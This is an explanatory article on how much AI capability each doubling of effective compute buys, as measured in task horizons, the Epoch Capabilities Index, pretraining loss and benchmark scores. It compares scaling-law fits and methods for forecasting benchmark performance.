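# How much AI capability each doubling of effective compute buys, and what that means for forecasts

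## What is the return per doubling, and why do forecasters need it?

The return per doubling is the gain in an AI model's capability from each doubling of the computation used to train it, counting better training methods as extra computation. Forecasters can estimate how fast developers add computing power and, less precisely, how fast training methods improve. They need the return per doubling to convert those estimates into a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do in a few years.

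Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI development, estimates 3×10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in March 2023. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶. Training compute grew by a factor of nearly 1,700 from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 10.7 doublings (arithmetic).

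Developers also learn to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, compared with an earlier date. If the methods of one year need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level of performance and the methods of two years later need only 10²⁴, efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the reference date, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the newer methods counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. This is a simplification, because it treats a better algorithm and a bigger cluster as interchangeable, which may not be true at every scale.

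Capability is harder to measure, and researchers use several methods. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored as the percentage solved. Any one benchmark separates models only over a limited range of ability, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale.

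The remaining measure, the task horizon, is the one forecasters quote most often in this debate. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first attempt each task, and for most tasks the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. METR then runs an AI agent on over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works, since the agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The human times represent a newcomer to the project, who lacks the background an employee would have. During 2026 METR began to mark horizons above 16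 hours as unreliable with its task suite.

### From inputs to capability

With these quantities in hand, the relation that governs the whole subject is short:

capability growth per year = return per doubling × doublings of effective compute per year

For the task horizon, both sides can be in doublings, and the relation has a neat form in logarithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the assumption that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, so that Y = F(AC), where C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier and F is any smooth function. They take the logarithm of both sides and differentiate with respect to time. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the growth rates of compute and algorithms simply add:

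g_Y = γ (g_C + g_A)

Here g_Y, g_C and g_A are the yearly logarithmic growth rates of the horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The elasticity γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each one percent rise in training compute, with the algorithms held fixed. It equals the number of horizon doublings per doubling of effective compute, which is the return per doubling for the horizon.

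So far, the formula's only empirical assumption is that compute and algorithms matter only through their product. The formula has some slope γ at any given moment, but a past slope is useful to a forecaster only if it persists. The slope stays the same at all scales only if F is a power law, meaning that Y is proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ. Each doubling of effective compute then multiplies the horizon by 2^γ, however long the horizon already is.

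Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 by comparing differently sized models within two open model families. That value implies that one doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and that doubling the horizon takes 2.2 doublings, or about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

The inputs in this example come from published work. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year (2.07 doublings) and algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold (1.82 doublings, using the unrounded figure), effective compute doubles 3.89 times a year. At a return of 0.454 horizon doublings per doubling of effective compute, the horizon doubles 1.77 times a year, or about once every 6.8 months.

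That is very close to the seven months that METR's researchers originally found for 2019 to 2025, but the match doesn't show that the inputs are right. Whitfill and colleagues got the 3.5-fold figure by dividing the observed growth of the horizon by their γ, subtracting the growth of training compute, and taking the remainder as algorithmic progress, so putting it back into the formula roughly reproduces the original trend. The example is useful for seeing how the parts fit together and what would happen if one of them changed.

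### How fast training compute has grown

Of the terms on the right-hand side, g_C has the best data, but its value depends on which models one counts and from when. The 4.2-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis of models released up to May 2024, and covers models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Training compute in that group grew faster until about 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small relative to the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

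| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doublings per year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 2.04 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | 2.41 |
| Ten largest at release | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 2.07 |
| The same, with two AlphaGo systems included | about 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× | 1.72 |
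| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× | 2.32 |

The two AlphaGo systems are game-playing programs whose developers spent most of the training compute on simulated games. They were so large for their time that including just these two models lowers the estimate of later growth from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Epoch reasonably left them out of its preferred fit, but warned that the date of the break and the growth rates were not robust. In 2024 it advised summarising the trend as four- to fivefold growth a year.

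The latest figure is at the top of that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's overview gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold for the same trend. In the worked example, fivefold growth would shorten the horizon's doubling time from 6.8 months to 6.4, if nothing else changed (arithmetic). But someone who infers past algorithmic progress as a remainder must lower that estimate by as much as they raise the one for compute, because the observed trend and γ together fix the sum of the two. The split between compute and algorithms therefore doesn't affect a fit of the past.

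### What happens when an input changes pace

A trend line of capability against release date keeps the same slope even if the inputs change. If forecasters split the growth rate into parts, including the return per doubling, they can change one part and calculate the effect on the forecast.

Growth in training compute depends on several things that could stop. The largest is increased spending. By the figures in Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar improves by only 49%. Longer training runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend would reach that limit around 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have also increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, which Epoch AI points out cannot continue once they hold a much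 larger share of the total. Their growth would then depend on chip production, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, not fivefold.

If compute growth in the worked example halves, from 2.07 doublings a year to about 1.04, and algorithms keep improving at the old rate, the horizon doubles every 9.2 months instead of every 6.8 (arithmetic).

That may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on the compute that developers use for experiments, so a slowdown in compute growth eventually slows algorithmic progress too. If all research compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast, and the doubling time in the example becomes 13.6 months (arithmetic). When they add human researchers as a second input that keeps growing as before, horizon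 growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%, and the doubling time becomes 12.3 months (arithmetic).

So the same slowdown leads to 9 months or about 13, depending on how one thinks research works, with γ at 0.454 throughout. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their view is contestable. They treat compute as the bottleneck, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up algorithmic research so much that progress accelerates without more chips.

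That assumption became harder to take for granted in 2026. From August to October, METR worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examining internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI in Anthropic's own research explained about 80% of the acceleration.

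On a plot against dates, this appears only as a bend in the line. In the identity, if g_C did not rise, then either g_A or the return did. The worked example's numbers illustrate the size of change required, although they describe a different measure and were not fitted to Anthropic. For the horizon to grow 1.9 times as fast with compute growth and γ unchanged, algorithmic efficiency would have to double about 5.3 times a year instead of 1.8 (arithmetic). A smaller rise would be enough if γ had also risen. Outsiders cannot check whether g_A, the return or both rose, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

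### Why a return must name its unit

The return can be measured in ECI points as well as in doublings of the task horizon, and the two measures behave differently. Epoch AI sets the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those anchors are arbitrary, but the scale is meant to be linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's task horizon.

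Suppose each doubling of effective compute adds 2.5 points. Every two doublings then add five points and double the time horizon. The return is constant in points but grows when measured in hours, because the same five points can take a model from ten minutes to twenty or from ten hours to twenty. Whether returns to compute are constant, rising or falling can therefore depend on the scale used, even when the models are the same.

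The conversion also lets forecasters compare claims about the index with claims about horizons. At the launch-time rate of five ECI points per horizon doubling, a γ of 0.454 corresponds to about 2.3 points per doubling of effective compute (arithmetic). Epoch AI finds that the frontier of the index has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, which at the same rate would be a horizon doubling every 4.3 months (arithmetic). That is considerably faster than the 6.8 months in the worked example, whose inputs mostly describe earlier years. But the five-point rate was observed at one moment and may have changed since.

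Benchmark percentages are less well behaved. In Epoch AI's model the expected score follows an S-shaped curve,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is now the model's capability in ECI points (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around the point where C equals D. Epoch's own illustration uses two benchmarks of equal difficulty, both at 145.4. As a model moves from 140 to 145, its expected score on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, goes from 39% to 49%. On the steeper ARC-AGI it goes from 25% to 48%. The same improvement in the model is worth 10 percentage points on one test and 23 on the other. Further up, between 165 and 170, those five points would add about one percentage point on ARC-AGI, because the model already solves nearly everything (arithmetic from the formula).

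Epoch fits the ECI from benchmark scores alone, with no assumption about release dates or compute, so a regular relationship between the ECI and compute would be a finding rather than a result of how the index is built. The horizon has its own built-in assumption, that success falls off smoothly with the logarithm of task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) tested that curve against two alternatives and found that it fit poorly mainly for middling models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the three curves nearly coincided.

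Loss can barely change while the other measures improve. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their base models by perplexity, another form of pretraining loss, and published OpenAI's own series. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted how little perplexity changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining, above all the shift to reasoning models. Changes in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces may distort the series, and OpenAI admits that the text sample behind it is small. But if the series is roughly right, a forecaster who measured only loss would have seen almost no return on OpenAI's work in those years.

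## How far does loss fall with each doubling of training compute?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 1.97 means that the right token got a probability of about 14%, as a geometric mean (arithmetic). Loss falls with training compute along a fairly simple curve:

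L(C) = E + K·C^(−a)

In the scaling law L(C) = E + K·C^(−a), C is training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because nobody can predict human text perfectly. K sets how much loss lies above this floor at a given compute, and the exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses L(C) = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155).

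The reducible loss, R = L − E, is the part of the loss above the floor. Doubling compute changes it from K·C^(−a) to K·(2C)^(−a), which is 2^(−a) times its previous value. Each doubling therefore removes the same share of the reducible loss, 1 − 2^(−a). Because less reducible loss remains each time, the loss falls by a smaller amount with each doubling.

### The constants, and why they differ

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted a curve of loss against compute with no floor. They expected loss to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their data. Their exponent for efficiently used compute is 0.050, so each doubling lowers total loss by 3.4% (1 − 2^−0.050).

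Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and separated the effect of model size from that of data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase one only by reducing the other. At the best split, called compute-optimal, the parameter and data terms of the loss shrink at the same rate, and the exponent for compute is a = αβ/(α+β). Their constants (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849, E = 1.69) give an exponent of 0.155, which works out to a 10.2% fall in reducible loss (the loss above E) per doubling of compute.

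Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those runs from the coloured dots in a published figure and refitted the same formula. They got a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which imply that loss above the floor falls 11.6% with each doubling of compute (arithmetic). The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The new fit puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. Their original fitted formula had implied about 70.

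The estimated return appears to triple between 2020 and 2024 because the percentages refer to different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues' 3.4% is a share of the whole loss, while the later figures are shares of the reducible part, above the floor. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6×10²³ FLOP. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, its loss is 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Those constants imply that another doubling of compute would remove 0.018, or 0.9% of the total. This is the smallest fall in total loss that any of the laws gives, although Besiroglu and colleagues' law has the steepest exponent.

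Most of the remaining disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues comes from accounting differences. They advised spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times more data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both in equal proportion. Hoffmann's team blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink during a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for every run, which made shorter training look worse than it was.

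Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that a bigger cause was Kaplan's team not counting embedding parameters, which translate tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a very small model. In Pearce and Song's tests, leaving out the embedding parameters moved the exponent for the best model size from 0.49 to 0.74, while switching between the two teams' schedules moved it only from 0.46 to 0.49. However, the models in these tests all had fewer than five million parameters. Pearce and Song then used the 2022 law to simulate the 2020 study, with small models, no embeddings and no loss floor. The compute exponent came out at 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan's team had measured before adjusting for batch size.

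The corrected fit is fairly robust. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind it were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the choice among them hardly mattered. A constant error in the counts would matter more. When they shifted every model's count by the same amount, up to about 40 million parameters in either direction, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at 0.366, that means reducible loss falls by about 9% to 13% with each doubling of compute (my calculation).

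### A 2026 fit that moves the floor

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds the effects of size and data, so it assumes that extra parameters are worth the same however much data a model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this and found that the two interact: raising both together lowers loss more than the separate effects would suggest. They put the two terms in brackets and raised the sum to a power k,

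L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which gives back the older law at k = 1. The exponent for compute becomes k·αβ/(α+β). They fitted both versions to two sets of training runs, an existing one called Farseer and their own SK-Grid.

| Fit | Floor E | Compute exponent a | Fall in reducible loss per doubling (arithmetic) | Doublings to halve it (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 3.4% | 20 |
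| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.155 | 10.2% | 6.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 11.6% | 5.6 |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid, additive | 1.75 | 0.162 | 10.6% | 6.2 |
| The same runs, with k = 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.105 | 7.0% | 9.5 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, additive | 0.45 | 0.127 | 8.4% | 7.9 |
| The same runs, with k = 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 4.9% | 14 |

The Farseer runs are therefore compatible with two readings: each doubling of compute cuts the loss above a floor of 0.45 by 8.4%, or it cuts the loss above a near-zero floor by 4.9%. Within the range of the data, both versions predict loss to within 1% on average. Videau and colleagues explain that none of their runs is large enough for loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor. They don't take the near-zero floor on Farseer literally. It is safer for forecasters to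 use the fall in total loss over a stated range of compute, since the fall in "reducible" loss partly depends on the choice of formula.

The choice of law matters more outside the range of the fitted data. On three larger SK-Grid runs of about 10²² FLOP, held out of the fit, the additive law was off by 5.2% and the new one by 0.7%. A doubling at that scale lowers total loss by roughly 2% (calculated here), so the additive law's error was larger than the drop in loss from two doublings. On the largest Farseer runs, however, the two laws were about equally accurate.

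### When developers train past the optimum

All the returns in the table assume the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this split, twenty tokens per parameter, optimises nothing else. Developers often choose to train a smaller model on far more data, because it takes less compute to run afterwards, even though it takes more compute to train to the same loss.

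The effect of overtraining on the measured return depends on whether the added compute goes to data or model size. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, doubling the data for a model with 7 billion parameters removes 11.0% of the reducible loss at 20 tokens per parameter, which is nearly the full return. At 320 tokens per parameter it removes only 5.8%, because the term for model size doesn't change. Doubling the model's size at that point instead, which also doubles compute, removes 15.9% (all three figures are calculated from the constants). Someone who compares models of different sizes trained on the same data will therefore tend to overestimate the return if the small ones are heavily overtrained, and someone who compares models of one size trained for longer will underestimate it.

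If a developer overtrains by the same factor at every scale, loss is higher throughout, but the return per doubling of compute stays close to 11.6%. At Chinchilla's compute, a model trained at ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters reaches a loss that an optimally trained model would reach with about 60% of the compute (our calculation).

These examples extend the additive law toward runs with lopsided ratios of tokens to parameters, where Videau and colleagues found its largest errors. Predicting such runs from balanced ones is also risky. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), laws fitted at one ratio predicted loss poorly at others, where Hoffmann's form explained 78% of the variation and Kaplan's 50%.

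### Are these returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scaling laws show very poor returns. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that on Kaplan and colleagues' graph, loss drops from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. This matches an exponent of 0.050, at which halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute required by a constant factor but don't change the exponent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that another halving would need another millionfold increase, and that one more after that was probably out of reach.

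The millionfold figure depends on leaving out the floor. With a floor, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute when calculated from Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, and 88 times when calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues'. Ord puts each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 70 times the compute, so one GPT generation roughly halves the reducible loss. The floor strengthens his case on total loss, however, because no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.97 if 1.82 of it is irreducible. Ord also notes that Hoffmann and colleagues' curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. He reads this as even worse scaling, but a floor alone would produce such a bend.

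Whether the return is poor depends on how much a small fall in loss improves capability, which neither way of counting measures. Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with the same compute but four times as many parameters, suggests the improvement can be large. Across 19 kinds of text, Chinchilla's loss was lower by 4% in the median case (arithmetic). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. This is only one pair of models, and how lower loss translates into higher scores in general is a separate problem.

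Small differences in loss may also matter because they add up over a text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts human writing better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For one doubling at Chinchilla's scale, that is roughly 145 tokens, or a longish paragraph (arithmetic).

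But Gundlach and colleagues use this formula to argue that returns diminish. Each doubling reduces loss by less than the one before, so the observer needs more and more text to notice the improvement. In their model, a leading developer's advantage over someone with a constant budget of $1,000 first widens and then narrows, even though the leader's spending keeps growing 3.6-fold a year.

Ord accepts that real-world impact may scale much better than loss does. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, also accepts the diminishing returns, but argues that scaling can continue if hardware, algorithms and systems repeatedly become more efficient, so that the next doubling stays affordable. That seems the right way to read the scaling laws in a forecast, because they describe how much compute progress takes, and the price of compute can fall.

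### Where loss stops being a good yardstick

A loss figure applies only to the text it was measured on. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and on how text is split into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. The same formula, fitted to two sets of runs, gave floors as different as the 0.45 and 1.75 in the table.

Improvement also varies by kind of text. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher was about 3% on mathematics problems, 11% on computer code and 16% on old books from Project Gutenberg (arithmetic). *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) found that raising training compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP had uneven effects across fields of knowledge. A forecaster who relies on an average over all text can therefore miss a large gain in the area they care about, such as code, or infer a gain there that didn't happen.

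Loss on human text also measures only how well a model imitates that text, so it misses much of what reinforcement learning adds by rewarding the model for completing tasks. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning changes what a model learns as well as how well it learns, so they are unsure whether their conclusions apply to it.

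## How does lower loss turn into higher benchmark scores?

Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, although its loss was only about 4% lower. To forecast scores, researchers need a rule for converting a fall in loss into a gain in points. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional method, which fits two curves in sequence. The first gives the loss for any amount of training compute, and the second gives the benchmark score for any loss. A forecaster puts a planned compute budget into the first curve and the resulting loss into the second.

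For the score curve, researchers often choose an S-shaped function:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the highest attainable score, L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k sets the curve's steepness. Gundlach and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to MMLU scores, after working out each model's loss from its size and training data.

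An example with invented numbers shows how the curve's shape affects scores. Suppose guessing on a four-option test earns 25%, the ceiling is 100%, the midpoint is at a loss of 2.10 and k is 40. The table shows how the score changes when loss falls by 0.05 at three places on the curve, and how much compute each fall takes. All figures are calculated, using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants from the previous section for compute.

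| Part of the curve | Loss | Score | Gain in points | Doublings of compute | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 2.25 to 2.20 | 25.2% to 26.3% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 2.125 to 2.075 | 45.2% to 79.8% | 34.7 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Top | 2.00 to 1.95 | 98.7% to 99.8% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The same fall in loss raises the score about thirty times as much in the middle of the curve as at either end. Each extra point takes the most compute at the top, because by then each fall in loss also takes more compute. A straight-line forecast based on the gain per doubling at the bottom would predict that reaching 80% takes 45 doublings, but on this curve it takes a little over three. A straight-line forecast from the middle would predict a score above 100% after one more doubling.

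There is decent evidence that a single curve relates loss to benchmark score when the training setup varies only a little. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 million to 600 million parameters were trained on either repeated text or paraphrases, and on each task all the runs fell on one curve. Fitting such a curve takes little compute, because researchers can test the checkpoints saved during a training run, each of which gives one loss and one score. But a single average loss may not be enough to predict scores accurately. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicted scores on 14 benchmarks with low error, but an accurate fit required losses on more than 200 separate sets of text.

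### Fitting scores to compute in one step

In the two-step method, any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. At the midpoint of the example curve, an error of 0.01 in loss, or half a percent, shifts the predicted score by 7.5 points (arithmetic).

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss altogether. At Apple, they ran 130 training experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, including multiple-choice science questions, grade-school mathematics and programming problems. With the ratio fixed at 20 tokens per parameter, they found that accuracy Q depends on training compute C as

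−ln Q = A / C^α

where A and α take different values for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one.

This is the power law for loss again, with −ln Q in place of the reducible loss. Each doubling of compute multiplies −ln Q by 2^(−α). If α were 0.3, one doubling would raise a score from 10% to 15%, from 40% to 48%, or from 90% to 92%. So this curve is S-shaped too, and the gain per doubling is largest when the score is around 37%, where −ln Q equals one.

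To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to training runs of 3×10¹⁸ to 6×10²¹ FLOP, leaving out results less than five points above chance. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on the mathematics test GSM8K. A more flexible formula with a bend in it was off by 2.5 points. A second version of the first formula, with separate terms for parameters and data, was off by 1.8 points on a held-out set that included models trained on 160 tokens per parameter.

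Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct law with the two-step method on their own runs. The average error was 1.5 points for the direct law, 4.4 for two steps with a straight line from loss to score, and 4.7 for two steps with an S-curve. They attribute the difference to errors that compound from one step to the next. That is probably part of the reason, but the two-step method also fit the smaller runs less well on average, before any extrapolation.

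An extrapolation of 6.7 times works out to only 2.7 doublings, or about 14 months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. The constants also apply to only one training recipe. When the team trained models on C4, a collection of web text, they performed at chance on code and mathematics, although the formula still fitted eight other benchmarks well. The experiments covered only pretraining, and the team expects later training stages to change the curves.

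### How multiple-choice scoring weakens the link

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve benchmarks to examine how multiple-choice scores are calculated. The testing program takes the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, converts it into a probability, and divides it by the total probability of all the listed options. It marks the question as right if the correct option has the largest share.

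For every question, they measured how closely the value at each stage correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage, but only about 40% did after the value was divided by the total for all the answer options. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

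A model's loss on the correct answer doesn't determine whether it gets a multiple-choice question right, because that also depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It answers correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them. Its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. More compute tends to raise the probability of the wrong options as well as the correct one, and for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by orders of magnitude.

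Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them was competing with the correct answer. A smoother metric, the Brier score, didn't help much because it also depends on the wrong options. Still, in the Apple experiments, the direct law predicted the overall score on the same ARC Challenge to within 0.7 points. Scores on single questions can therefore be erratic while their average rises smoothly, at least within one carefully controlled series of models.

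### Do abilities appear suddenly?

On some tests, small models score at chance or near zero, while somewhat larger models do well. Since 2022, researchers have called such abilities "emergent" and argued over whether the jump comes from the models or from how the tests are scored.

An all-or-nothing metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right with the same probability, then raising that probability from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% raises the share of correct answers from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. A test with a few hundred questions would make the jump look even sharper, because it could hardly distinguish 0.1% from zero.

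Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump, however. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs persisted under other metrics. Other researchers claimed in 2024 that scores are predictable, but only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold. If so, a forecaster who only has results from models that haven't reached that threshold has no trend to extend.

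*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) measures progress below that point by making a benchmark gradually easier. Either the model sees part of a worked solution, or a stronger model influences its choice of words. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that get almost nothing right without it.

Their main test used Delphi, a series of language models trained with 3×10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, the unaided models score near zero until 10²² FLOP. When shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9×10¹⁸ FLOP upward scores above 7%. The team fitted one law relating score to both compute and the share of the solution shown, then set that share to zero to predict the unaided score. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the largest model's actual score, 25.9%, to within 3 points, an extrapolation of ten doublings of compute.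 A standard S-curve fitted to the unaided scores of the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

Across Delphi and several families of finished open models, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. Without hints, the standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that a 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. The method needs verified worked solutions. The Delphi forecasts also relied on repeated training runs, and their average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 with only one run at each level of compute.

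These results favour the view that ability often grows gradually while the score stays flat, but they don't rule out real jumps on other tasks. A forecaster with only the published scores would still have seen almost no improvement on GSM8K until 10²² FLOP, followed by a rapid rise.

### How often do the curves hold?

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling on benchmarks, and sorted its 46 tasks by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores worsened, rose and then fell, showed no trend, jumped, or were too noisy to judge.

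The 39% figure counts a task as predictable only if its score followed a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Lourie and colleagues put S-shaped improvement in the "breakthrough" group because it is hard to extrapolate, so some of the tasks that fail their test would fit the logistic curve in the two-step method well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a less discouraging result for logistic curves, which missed accuracy on 66 tasks by an average of 3.56%. A neural network that learned to predict from past scores and token-level losses reduced the error to 1.99%, which suggests that no single shape suits every task.

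Small changes in the experiment can also affect how scores appear to vary with loss. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in one group's results and went up and down in the other's. One difference between the two setups was the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one group's results showed no apparent trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

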